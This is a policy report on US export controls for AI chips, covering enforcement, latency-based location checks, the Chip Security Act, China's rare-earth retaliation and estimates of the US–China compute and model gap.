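BIS usually learns where an AI chip has gone from the company that sold it, which may know only the first buyer. BIS can also inspect sites and follow up tips, but in July 2026 it had only 25 enforcement officials outside the United States. The main proposal for locating chips on a larger scale is to make them answer signals sent over the internet, because a chip that replies quickly enough must be near the server that sent the signal. In early December Congress was close to requiring some kind of check on exported AI chips, and location signals were one of the methods under consideration.

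### Customer checks, penalties and informants

Exporters make the first check. Before a sale, they should find out who will use the chips, who owns that customer and what the chips are for. The November 2026 rule requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in embargoed countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

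Software can help vet customers by searching corporate filings for hidden owners. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also suggests comparing the customer's stated purpose with its actual business. That might have raised questions about a deal described in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, in which more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. A drug company may well want AI servers, but few need a thousand. Even a careful check before the sale can't show what the customer will do with the chips afterward.

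Exporters who expect to be fined for mistakes have a stronger reason to check. Kessler (2026) told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that BIS had imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. In one of the largest recent cases, the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed in 2026 to pay $252 million. It had sent chipmaking machines to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to SMIC without the licences it needed. The law caps the penalty at twice the value of the sales, so the machines must have been worth at least $126 million.

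The penalty was still only about three days' revenue for Applied Materials. If a toolmaker earned 30 cents of profit and risked a two-dollar fine for each dollar of illegal sales, those sales would be profitable on average unless BIS caught more than 15% of them. Managers also have to consider prison and the company's reputation, but in this example the chance of detection matters as much as the size of the fine.

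Employees often know about violations that an outsider would miss. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would create a programme at BIS to reward informants (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A similar programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. At those rates, an informant in the Applied Materials case could have received between $25 million and $76 million. Rewards that large could tempt even a well-paid member of a smuggling network, and they would cost the government far less than hiring enough inspectors to find the same evidence.

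### How many inspectors does BIS have?

BIS has a budget of $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. About half goes to the enforcement unit, which covers every kind of controlled export and not just AI chips. The administration has asked Congress for much more:

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
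| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

If each of the 25 officials abroad visited two sites a week, they would make about 2,500 visits a year. Kessler told Congress that his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

More money would take time to have an effect. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted 585 funded positions across BIS in 2024 and found that the agency had no long-term workforce plan. The 2027 budget request would raise the total to 1,077, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Avellar thinks even this would leave BIS short of resources and suggests that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the checking.

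### What paperwork and inspections miss

A server's customs papers list a customs code, a description, a value and a destination, most of which the exporter wrote. Ordinary servers and AI servers can have the same customs code. The American category 3A090 belongs to a separate system for export controls, and an officer cannot see which chips are inside a sealed server. A high price is a clue, but only if the exporter declares it honestly. If a server travels through Malaysia, the papers for the first leg may be accurate, because any offence happens later.

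Companies have sometimes sent employees to follow a batch of chips from the factory to the customer, which Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls expensive and open to abuse. Tracking devices are a cheaper method. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities secretly put them in shipments they thought likely to be diverted. A tracker can provide strong evidence about one shipment, but investigators must already suspect that shipment.

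An inspection shows what is in a building on one day, but an AI server can run for five years or more, and its owner can move it the week after the inspection. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that even that day's count may be wrong. Inspectors learn more if they arrive unannounced and test the machines. Video inspections cost less, but Avellar warns that a dishonest operator could stage one or fake the video with AI.

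### What Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan enforce

American agents also need a foreign government's help to investigate on its territory. When BIS checked a site in Singapore in June 2025 during the Megaspeed investigation, its agents went with local law-enforcement officials, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). What local officials can do depends partly on their own country's laws.

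Singapore controls exports of goods on internationally agreed lists, but its government says it has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls. It does prosecute people who lie to suppliers. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly deceiving server companies about who would use the machines. Under this approach, the police need evidence of a false statement, and an openly declared sale to China might not break Singapore's law.

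Malaysia requires a permit to export American AI chips or send them through the country, and companies must notify the government at least 30 days beforehand. This gives officials time to question declared shipments, but they still have to find undeclared ones by other means.

Taiwan has its own permit system for strategic high-technology goods, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to the list of organisations that exporters cannot supply without permission. Taiwan is better placed than the other two to stop diversion early because Taiwanese companies assemble so many of the servers. The Keelung prosecutors built their case partly on false export forms, which they could check against the contents of the boxes.

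### Timing a chip's reply

Location checks based on signal delay could cover far more chips than inspectors can visit. They depend on a physical limit: light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A check would work like this:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret digital key and sends it back.
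3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
4. It halves the time, because the signal travelled both ways, and multiplies by 200 kilometres per millisecond.

If a signal's round trip between a server and a chip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. If the server is in Singapore, this rules out mainland China. Even Hainan, the island at China's southern edge, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds.

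| Round trip to Singapore | Maximum distance | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | Singapore, southern Malaysia or nearby parts of Indonesia |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | A much larger area, but not mainland China |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Much of South-East Asia or southern China |

The estimate is rough because real networks are slower than the physical limit. Cables bend around coasts, data may take an indirect route, and routers add delays. A chip 400 kilometres away could in theory reply in 4 milliseconds but might take 10. Such delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, never closer, so only a fast reply is good evidence of where a chip is. More landmark servers near large data centres would make the estimate more precise.

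Tang and Tran report that early versions were accurate to within a few hundred miles. That is accurate enough for chips in Malaysia, but can be too imprecise for places close to China. Taipei is about 250 kilometres from the Chinese city of Fuzhou, so a server in Taipei would have to receive a chip's reply in less than 2.5 milliseconds to rule out that the chip was in Fuzhou.

The timing is useful only if the right chip replies. The chip needs a secret key that nobody can copy out of it, and the server needs a reliable record of which signature belongs to which chip. If someone could copy the key, a computer in Malaysia could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Passing the message on to Shenzhen would not work, because the extra distance would delay the reply. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes this method as much harder to fake than GPS, though less precise, and recommends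 combining it with a central register of chips. It also found that a software-only version looked feasible and relatively cheap. Some chips can already sign messages with such a key.

A chip can reply only when it is switched on and connected, so the method reveals little while servers are in transit or in a warehouse. A smuggler can also keep a chip offline. But a chip that should be running and doesn't reply is a useful lead. Suppose exporters have sold two million chips abroad, 50,000 of which are in China and never reply, and 1% of the rest don't reply for innocent reasons such as repairs. BIS would have a list of 69,500 chips, about 72% of them in China. Inspectors would still have to work out who last held each chip on the list, but they could ignore the other 1.93 million.

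### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has software that can show which country some of its chips are in. The company announced it in December 2025 as an option for data-centre operators and said it was not a "kill switch" that would let Nvidia disable a chip. According to Tang and Tran, it appeared to work only on Blackwell-class chips. Operators can use it to track their own equipment, but smugglers are very unlikely to install it.

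The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check on where chips are. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*. The charges in the Super Micro case a week earlier had given the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

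Despite its reputation as a tracking bill, the act does not necessarily require location signals. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable methods:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the customer's site
- certificates from an American company that keeps continuous, secure control of the chips
- location checks through a trusted landmark server
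- other methods that the Commerce Department approves

The committee's version of March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the act becomes law to require one of these for exported AI chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the original bill allowed 180 days, and that stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory for about four years. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance. Both are fair readings of the text. The department could act sooner and insist on surprise visits, but the committee's version would not require either.

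The annual defence bill included the act by 8 December, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text. The bill was not yet law, but Shepardson and Freifeld report that the House could vote on it the same week. According to Chris McGuire, the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips.

### Cost, privacy and the fear of back doors

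The chip industry doubts that tracking will work. In March 2026 SIA called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia, an SIA member, was more confident in private. He recalls its representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this" when he discussed the technical details with them, as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about his account. Nvidia's own software makes his account believable, at least for newer chips.

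CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, gives the most careful assessment. It finds the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and prefers a central system of timed signals, with inspectors to follow up leads. Over time this would cost less than relying on inspections alone, because the signals can cover more chips without a matching increase in staff. But the report says the method has significant shortcomings, which policymakers have given too little attention.

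Governments also learn little about a chip's use from its location. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A timed signal cannot distinguish between the two, so it would not help BIS enforce its limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. The article also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, but this objection is less convincing for a system that only needs to establish periodically that a chip is outside China.

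Privacy depends more on how the system is designed and run than on the signal itself. Knowing that a chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore reveals little, but a register of every chip's owner would contain sensitive commercial information. The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, says that timed signals protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. CSET recommends that an independent organisation, certified by BIS, run the servers, which would reduce the risk that Nvidia or the government misuses the data.

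Supporters also argue that better checks would let the United States approve more exports. This is their best argument after the November rule, which made honest Malaysian companies apply for licences because of what smugglers might do. An operator that could show its chips were still in Malaysia would have a good case for easier treatment. But BIS has not promised this, and without it customers would pay for the checks and get little in return.

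China objects on security grounds. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the H20, hidden ways to access or control the chip from outside. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claimed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and argued that adding them would make the chips vulnerable to hackers.

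The regulator published no evidence of a back door, and signing a random number does not give anyone control of a chip. The fear of a back door is still understandable. Reuters reported the hidden trackers two weeks later, although they were in shipments and not part of the chips. New software can also have flaws, and the committee's version of the act would let the Commerce Department require unspecified "enhanced" mechanisms later. The requirement would apparently also cover licensed sales to China, so Beijing might have to decide whether its companies could use American chips that report to a server outside its control.

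## How has Beijing answered the controls?

China's strongest answer to US pressure has been to restrict exports of minerals that American companies need. In November 2025 the threat of a rare-earth shortage helped persuade Washington to suspend a rule that would have restricted thousands of Chinese companies. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. But China's mineral restrictions have not stopped the United States from adopting new chip controls, including the remote-access rule of November 2026. Beijing has also acted against Micron and Nvidia, discouraged purchases of American chips, and drafted limits on exports of Chinese technology.

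### From gallium to rare earths

On 1 August 2023, China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium. Exporters must tell the Ministry of Commerce who will use the metal and for what, and the ministry has up to 45 working days to decide. China produces nearly all the world's newly refined gallium and more than half its germanium. AI accelerators need little of either, but data centres use gallium in the lasers of their optical links and germanium in the fibre. Armed forces need gallium for radar and germanium for night-vision lenses.

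On 3 December 2024, a day after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The same notice banned sales to American military users of all "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

The metals ban did limited damage. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete halt to China's gallium and germanium exports would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, about 0.01% of its annual output. Traders also got around the ban by shipping through third countries, just as Nvidia servers have reached China despite US controls. Reuters reported that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December and April, more than in almost the previous three years combined.

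Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, were a much stronger weapon. In April 2025 China began requiring licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them, in retaliation for President Trump's tariffs, not chip controls. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains that two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, are critical for high-performance magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Similar magnets drive the motors that position wafers in chipmaking machines. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, so buyers had few alternatives. Its magnet exports in May 2025 were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had to stop a Chicago car factory for a week.

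Washington retaliated in late May by restricting sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restrictions in early July after Beijing agreed to issue more rare-earth licences. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that month that letting Nvidia sell the H20 again was also part of the deal on magnets.

### The bargain of autumn 2025

On 30 September 2025, BIS published the affiliates rule, which covers companies at least half owned by organisations on the Entity List. According to BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the rule adds together the stakes of all listed owners. A supplier owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another would therefore face the restrictions, even though neither company controlled it.

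China replied on 9 October with a package of new controls. A digest from 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2025), a Shenzhen government trade office, lists rare earths and the equipment for processing them, superhard materials, and goods for making lithium batteries. The most ambitious parts closely resembled American export law:

| American rule | Chinese counterpart |
|---|---|
| Foreign goods need a licence if controlled US content exceeds a limit, usually 25% of their value | Certain foreign goods need one if listed Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1% of their value |
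| The foreign direct product rule covers goods made with US technology | A similar rule covers certain goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology |
| US citizens need a licence to support advanced chip production in China | Chinese citizens need one to export technology for rare-earth mining, refining or magnet-making |
| Sellers need a licence if they know of a forbidden use | Sellers of uncontrolled goods need one if they know the goods will help foreign rare-earth production |

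The last two Chinese rules are in *公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定* (2025), issued by China's Ministry of Commerce. The 0.1% limit would have been hard to avoid. A $100 million machine would need more than $25 million of controlled American parts to exceed the usual US limit, but only $100,000 of listed Chinese rare earths to reach the Chinese limit. Beijing said it would review applications case by case if the goods were for making chips at 14 nanometres or below, so it could have slowed work at TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

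Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, then made a deal with Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. BIS suspended the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026, and Washington cut one of its tariffs on Chinese goods from 20% to 10%. China suspended the October package for a year, before the rule on foreign-made goods had taken effect. The Ministry of Commerce's *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025) also suspended the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November 2026.

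BIS estimated that suspending the affiliates rule would save exporters only 245 licence applications in a year. That probably understates what Beijing gained, because many suppliers would have dropped an affected customer instead of applying.

### What happened when the year was up

Both governments extended the deal in November 2026, but only by about two months. BIS extended its suspension on 9 November, and China extended most of its suspensions the same day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China extended the suspension covering the metals two weeks later.

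| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US affiliates rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's package of October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's licences for seven rare earths | In force since April 2025 |
| China's ban on dual-use sales to US military users | In force since December 2024 |

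China's concessions under the truce were limited. It can still delay or refuse licences for the seven rare earths, including those that matter most for missiles. Beijing also extended its suspension of separate measures against 16 American companies it had blacklisted in April 2025, but exporters must still apply for a licence to sell them dual-use goods, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

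Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year, and decided very little. Their earlier meetings, in Beijing in May and Washington in September, had produced new bodies for discussing trade and investment, a $30 billion framework for cutting tariffs, and an extension of the truce. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a hug and an hour of friendly talks that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The two governments agreed to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. The leaders expected to meet again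 in Miami in December.

### Pressure on Micron and Nvidia

China took its first major action against an American chipmaker in May 2023, when the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. It said the products posed serious security risks but published no technical evidence. Micron was a convenient target because Chinese buyers could get ordinary memory from Samsung and SK Hynix instead. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China. The loss matters less to Micron during a worldwide memory shortage because other customers will buy what it makes.

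Nvidia faced conflicting demands from Beijing and Washington. When it bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, China's market regulator approved the deal on condition that Nvidia kept supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. Washington later barred Nvidia from selling them its best chips. The Chinese regulator opened an investigation in December 2024. In September 2025, during trade talks in Madrid, it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's anti-monopoly law, but gave no details. The law allows fines of 1% to 10% of a year's sales. The White House said after the autumn deal that China would take steps to end its investigations of American chip companies, so Beijing seems to have used the investigations partly as something to trade.

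### Why Beijing discouraged H20 and H200 orders

Chinese officials have also restricted purchases that Washington allowed. In August 2025 they urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, according to the Financial Times, the internet regulator told large technology companies to cancel orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed for China. Reuters reported in November that state-funded data centres could use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones.

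Beijing found the H200 harder to refuse because Chinese companies needed it for training. Reuters reported in January 2026 that customs officers had been told not to let it in. By July, Beijing was willing to approve limited numbers for training.

This policy may have deprived China of a lot of computing power. Nvidia's licensed sales equalled about 89,000 H200s, while IFP's middle estimate of the American cap was 787,500. The gap of roughly 700,000 chips equals almost two-thirds of the computing power that Chinese companies will produce in 2026. Beijing was only partly responsible for the shortfall, because American licences also came slowly and Nvidia moved factory capacity to other products.

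Beijing's policy of keeping H200s out did little for Huawei's sales in 2026, because Huawei could already sell every Ascend chip it made. The policy makes more sense as preparation for later years. Companies that cannot count on Nvidia have to adapt their software to Chinese chips now, and Huawei will find it easier to keep them as customers when supply improves. The policy also makes the H200 less useful to Washington in negotiations.

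### Limits on exporting Chinese technology

China also controls technology exports through a catalogue with one list of banned technologies and a longer list of restricted ones, as CSET explains in its translation of the July 2025 version. That revision added ways of making lithium batteries. On 16 October 2026 the government proposed adding 40 more technologies, 23 of them related to AI (Xinhua, *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见*, 2026). It would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26.

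The draft's chip provisions attracted attention in December because they cover memory technology. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the draft covers designs for AI chips that place or stack several dies in one package, and for three-dimensional flash memory. YMTC, China's leading flash maker, makes memory cells on one wafer and their control circuits on another, then joins the two. Downing reports that the draft would cover this wafer-bonding technology and could threaten patent licences that Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly agreed with the company. The draft also covers some DRAM technology, but not finished memory chips or drives.

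The catalogue is still a draft, and the public could comment until 15 November, but its registration requirement has applied since 16 October. Exporters must register any listed technology before transferring it, including by licensing Chinese intellectual property to foreigners. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* notes that they must also register deals already under way. The Korean companies may therefore face some paperwork even if Beijing never refuses a licence.

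China does not want these rules to cut off its own AI companies. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, relay the ministry's explanation:

- Technology that is already public, through open-source releases or academic papers, would be exempt.
- Letting foreigners use a Chinese model over the internet would not count as exporting it.
- Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines would count.
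- Companies could get automatic licences for technology they export to have chips made abroad or to run their own data centres there.

A month later, BIS tightened its controls on Chinese chip orders with foreign foundries, so an automatic licence from Beijing may do little for a company that wants its chips made abroad.

### Do minerals give China a veto?

After the autumn truce, many American critics concluded that Beijing could block any new US chip control by threatening to withhold rare earths. Some evidence supported this view. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that, to protect the truce, the administration had dropped a plan to sanction China's Ministry of State Security and would not adopt major new export controls. BIS has also kept the affiliates rule suspended.

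Events since then do not suggest that Beijing has a veto over US controls. In April 2026 the Commerce Department sent letters ordering American toolmakers to stop supplying several factories of Hua Hong, a large Chinese foundry, according to FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026). Trump went to Beijing the next month anyway. On 31 May BIS confirmed that exporters needed licences to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

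China did retaliate in June, but narrowly. Two weeks after the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of Chinese military companies, China banned dual-use exports to ten American companies, including drone makers and rare-earth businesses. It also barred its government from buying products made by 46 companies, most of them in defence. Neither measure cut off minerals to American industry as a whole. *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026), by CISTEC, a Japanese centre that studies export controls, describes both measures.

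The remote-access rule is the best test of Beijing's response because it was public and broad, and it took effect at a bad time for diplomacy, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Tao, China's Commerce Ministry said on 17 November that it "firmly opposed" the rule, saying it interfered in normal trade with other countries and disrupted chip supply chains. A week later, Beijing extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a researcher at a Chinese trade institute who called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility".

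Beijing may be waiting, since it can let the rare-earth suspension lapse on 10 January. But each cut-off encourages other countries to pay for mines and refineries that would permanently weaken China's position, and Washington could respond by bringing back the affiliates rule. That rule would hurt far more Chinese companies than the November controls, which may be why China has been able to keep the rule suspended but not to prevent those controls.

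## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

Chinese companies have roughly a seventh of the AI computing power available in the United States, and the controls are almost certainly a large part of the reason. Their effect on China's best models is much harder to see, since in late 2026 those models were only about three to seven months behind the best American ones. The effect of the chip shortage is clearer in Chinese companies' struggle to serve their customers. China's chip industry has grown quickly under the controls but still produces far less than Nvidia.

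### How much computing power does China have?

Almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, so Epoch AI used customs records to trace which countries received them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. In the first half of 2026, the US share rose to 78%, according to Yam News, a Taiwanese news site. China received 18% of the chips by number, but a larger share of its chips were slow, partly because of the export limits.

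Customs records are a poor guide to chips that Chinese companies make and package at home, and they count a chip rented in Malaysia as Malaysian. Other estimates cover different things:

- Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, counts everything Chinese firms can use, at home or abroad. It expects the American advantage to peak at seven to one in 2027 if Washington takes a lenient approach.
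- Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the advantage at nine to one.
- David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites IFP's estimates of production in 2026. They give the United States the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000, a ratio of at least 43 to one.

The gap in production is much wider than the gap in use because Chinese companies also have licensed, smuggled and rented Nvidia chips.

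Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They inferred the buildings' electrical power from the cooling equipment outside, then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs were operating there, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% range 36,000 to 141,000). Even at the top of that range, the campus would have an eighth of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

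Nvidia's earlier sales give a rough idea of how much the controls widened the gap in computing power between the two countries. In 2023 the company said China had historically provided 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had received 22% of the computing power delivered since 2022, and every other country's share had shrunk in proportion, the American lead would be a little under three to one instead of seven to one. This probably overstates the effect of the controls, because American cloud companies have greatly increased their spending since 2022 and might have taken a larger share anyway.

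### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

The most recent general estimate is by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each open-weight model, meaning one whose weights (parameters) anyone can download, he took its score on an index of benchmarks and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

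| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days to 93 only because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. A gap measured on any one date therefore depends partly on release schedules. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

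The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026 Epoch AI combined the results of several security tests into one score. On that score, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Moonshot has since published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the model on three new simulated networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that Kimi did about as well as the Anthropic model, which was released in June, five months before Kimi's weights.

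CNAS (2025) forecast that the gap between American and Chinese AI should widen if technical trends continued and the controls increasingly hindered China. So far the gap has narrowed. AISI put it at six to ten months in cybersecurity for most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026, and says it has stayed broadly the same since. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release was half of DeepSeek-R1's in January 2025. But a shorter lag does not necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability, because the best models have improved faster since late 2024, as Bogaart and colleagues note.

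The choice of tests also affects the measured gap. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* compares the models of 2023 on four benchmarks of the time, which consisted mostly of simple questions. Any good model can now answer nearly all of them, so those tests would show almost no gap today.

### Can Chinese companies serve their users?

A company trains a model once, but it needs more computing power for every additional user. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory, so it takes ten chips to hold one copy of the model, with almost no room left for users' conversations.

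Nobody publishes a good measure of how much demand Chinese companies fail to meet, so the best evidence is what their leaders say. Feith notes that executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have all described shortages in public. Some examples:

- Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips.
- Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less that year than planned, because of the limited supply of AI chips.
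- Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

Some of this would have happened without the controls. American companies were short of chips too, and by November 2025 Beijing was discouraging purchases of the H20. Executives may also exaggerate in the hope of government help. Still, Tencent had money it could not spend on the chips it wanted, and a Chinese company has little to gain from telling investors that.

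Chinese companies can partly get around the shortage by publishing their models' weights. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that this could spread Kimi K3 far beyond Moonshot's own computing infrastructure. Many of the companies that run such models use Nvidia chips that Moonshot could not buy. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American leadership in chips and cloud services thus helps America's Chinese competitors. The controls probably limit Chinese companies' AI revenue more than they limit the number of people who use Chinese models.

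### What have the controls done to China's chip industry?

Limits on Nvidia's sales to China give Huawei and its Chinese rivals more customers, but limits on chipmaking machines and memory keep them from making enough chips for those customers.

Huawei's output of Ascend processors nearly doubled in 2026, but the chips are far behind Nvidia's. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* compared the two companies' published plans and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei has since brought forward the release of its next generation of chips, so that forecast may be too high. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 but not to catch Nvidia, because the controls restrict the main ways it could produce more computing power.

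In August 2026, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026) rated China level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, but judged that the G7 group dominated both chips and cloud computing. The controls can therefore look like a failure or a success, depending on whether one looks only at models or only at chips.

### The argument that the controls are working, but slowly

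Supporters of the controls argue that it is too early to judge them by China's models. In 2026, Chinese companies were still using chips they had bought before the rules became strict. The rules also had large gaps. Chinese companies could buy the H800 until October 2023 and high-bandwidth memory until the end of 2024, and they could rent large numbers of Nvidia chips abroad until November 2026. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, so its success is weak evidence of what a Chinese company could do without them. Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory is also nearly gone, so 2027 should be the first year without any of these supplies, apart from smuggling and small rentals.

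Meanwhile, the leading companies keep using more chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) notes that AI training grew from two chips in 2012 to clusters of hundreds of thousands in 2025. To match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, a Chinese company might need 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Based on the power use of each company's large systems, the Ascends would draw about 440 megawatts, compared with about 200 for the B200s.

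A steady difference in growth rates also compounds quickly. The amount of AI computing power the world adds each year has grown by a factor of about 2.5 annually since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If America starts out adding seven times as much as China, and its additions grow at that rate while China's double each year, America will be adding almost 14 times as much as China after three years.

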